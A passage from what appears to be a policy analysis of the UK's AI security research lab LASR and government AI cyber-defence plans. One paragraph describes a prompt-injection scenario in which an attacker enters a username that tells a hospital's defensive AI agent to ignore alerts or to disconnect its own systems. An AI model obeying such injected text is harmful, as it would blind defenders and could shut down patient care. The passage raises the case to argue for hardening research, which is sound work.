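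Jarvis's argument matters more than the omission, which proves little because a new speaker has no obligation to promote his predecessor's project. Earlier that month Anthropic had revealed Claude Mythos, a model that found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems during testing. Jarvis told delegates that the government would have to build AI defences on a national scale that could find and fix weaknesses in critical networks by themselves. He invited the companies that develop the most advanced models to help build them, and warned that "off-the-shelf vendor solutions" would not be enough for critical infrastructure.

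LASR was not designed for that job. Its industry work has brought together small British companies and Cisco, none of which develops the most advanced models, and most of its published research agenda is about protecting AI rather than using it to protect networks. Government funding has since followed Jarvis's priority. Stan (2026), in *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package*, reported in October that AI cyber defence would receive £130 million, more than eight times the total ministers have announced for LASR.

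The NCSC's annual review of the year to August 2026 (NCSC, 2026) includes a chapter on the future of cyber defence. One part, *Cyber Shield* (NCSC, 2026), describes a national programme to build "agentic detection, analysis and response", in which AI agents would look for signs of an attack, work out what was happening and act on it.

Such a programme will need answers to LASR's questions, whether or not they come from LASR, because a defensive agent has to read material that attackers control. For example, an attacker trying to log in to a hospital's computer could type, in place of a user name, a sentence telling the agent to ignore further alerts because the machine is undergoing maintenance. The agent would read that sentence in the log of failed logins, and the prompt injection may work. An agent with permission to disconnect machines is even more dangerous, because an attacker might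 use a prompt injection to make it shut down the hospital's own systems.

This is one reason defenders have to be more careful with AI than attackers. Martin reported that Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, warned in September 2026 that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely. An attacker can usually try another target if an agent makes a mistake, but a hospital may have to cancel operations. Research that made agents harder to hijack would let defenders give them more freedom. LASR has run a programme on agentic AI but has not published the results.

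Ministers have given other new work to the NCSC and AISI. On 12 October 2026 the Cabinet Office announced four headline measures, none of which mentions LASR. They are to extend two pilots that used advanced AI to find and fix more than 1,000 potential weaknesses in government systems, consider new rules on reporting AI incidents and near misses, prepare for emergencies involving AI agents, and test the latest models. The Cabinet Office also promised support for AI verification, which means checking claims about how a system was developed and tested. The Turing's 2024 question about whether a model really learned from the dataset its maker named belongs to this field, so LASR could have a role when the government publishes the details.

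The National Cyber Action Plan, a strategy for defending the wider economy, is the document most likely to define that role, but it has not been published. It was originally due by the end of 2025. Ministers were close to publishing it in July 2026 but postponed it when Keir Starmer resigned as prime minister, then missed a date in mid-November. Martin (2026), in *UK’s long-awaited National Cyber Action Plan delayed again*, reported that officials were aiming for 9 December. A House of Lords committee had just warned that the government "appears complacent" about potentially catastrophic risks, including cyber attacks. The government had already published DSIT's similarly named *Government Cyber Action Plan*, a separate policy for protecting public services.

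### What LASR tells the public

LASR's website should be the easiest way for people outside the partnership to learn what its researchers have found. The closure notice for LASR Connect, LASR's online community, directs people there for "the latest updates, research, and events".

On its website in March 2026, LASR described its research areas but named no papers or findings. The news page had one item, the December 2025 announcement in which Plexal and Cisco invited small companies to apply to the supply chain programme. Researchers had already published the first version of the national checklist by March, and the supply chain white paper came out that month.

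On 26 May the LASR home page had a heading about its "latest findings" but named none, and it still contained Latin filler text eighteen months after the launch. Partners had already published some papers, and listing them would cost almost nothing. Still, a small programme may reasonably spend its money on researchers rather than on its website, and web pages are a poor measure of research.

LASR's "about" page lists four aims: to connect people working on AI security, improve how organisations build and use AI, share insights, and bring products to market. Advising the government is not among them, though government agencies probably benefit most from the research. GCHQ and the NCSC can hear about results in meetings, so they do not need a website. A hospital trust or local council that wants to buy an AI system has no official in those meetings, and in spring 2026 it would have found no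 list of LASR's findings to consult.
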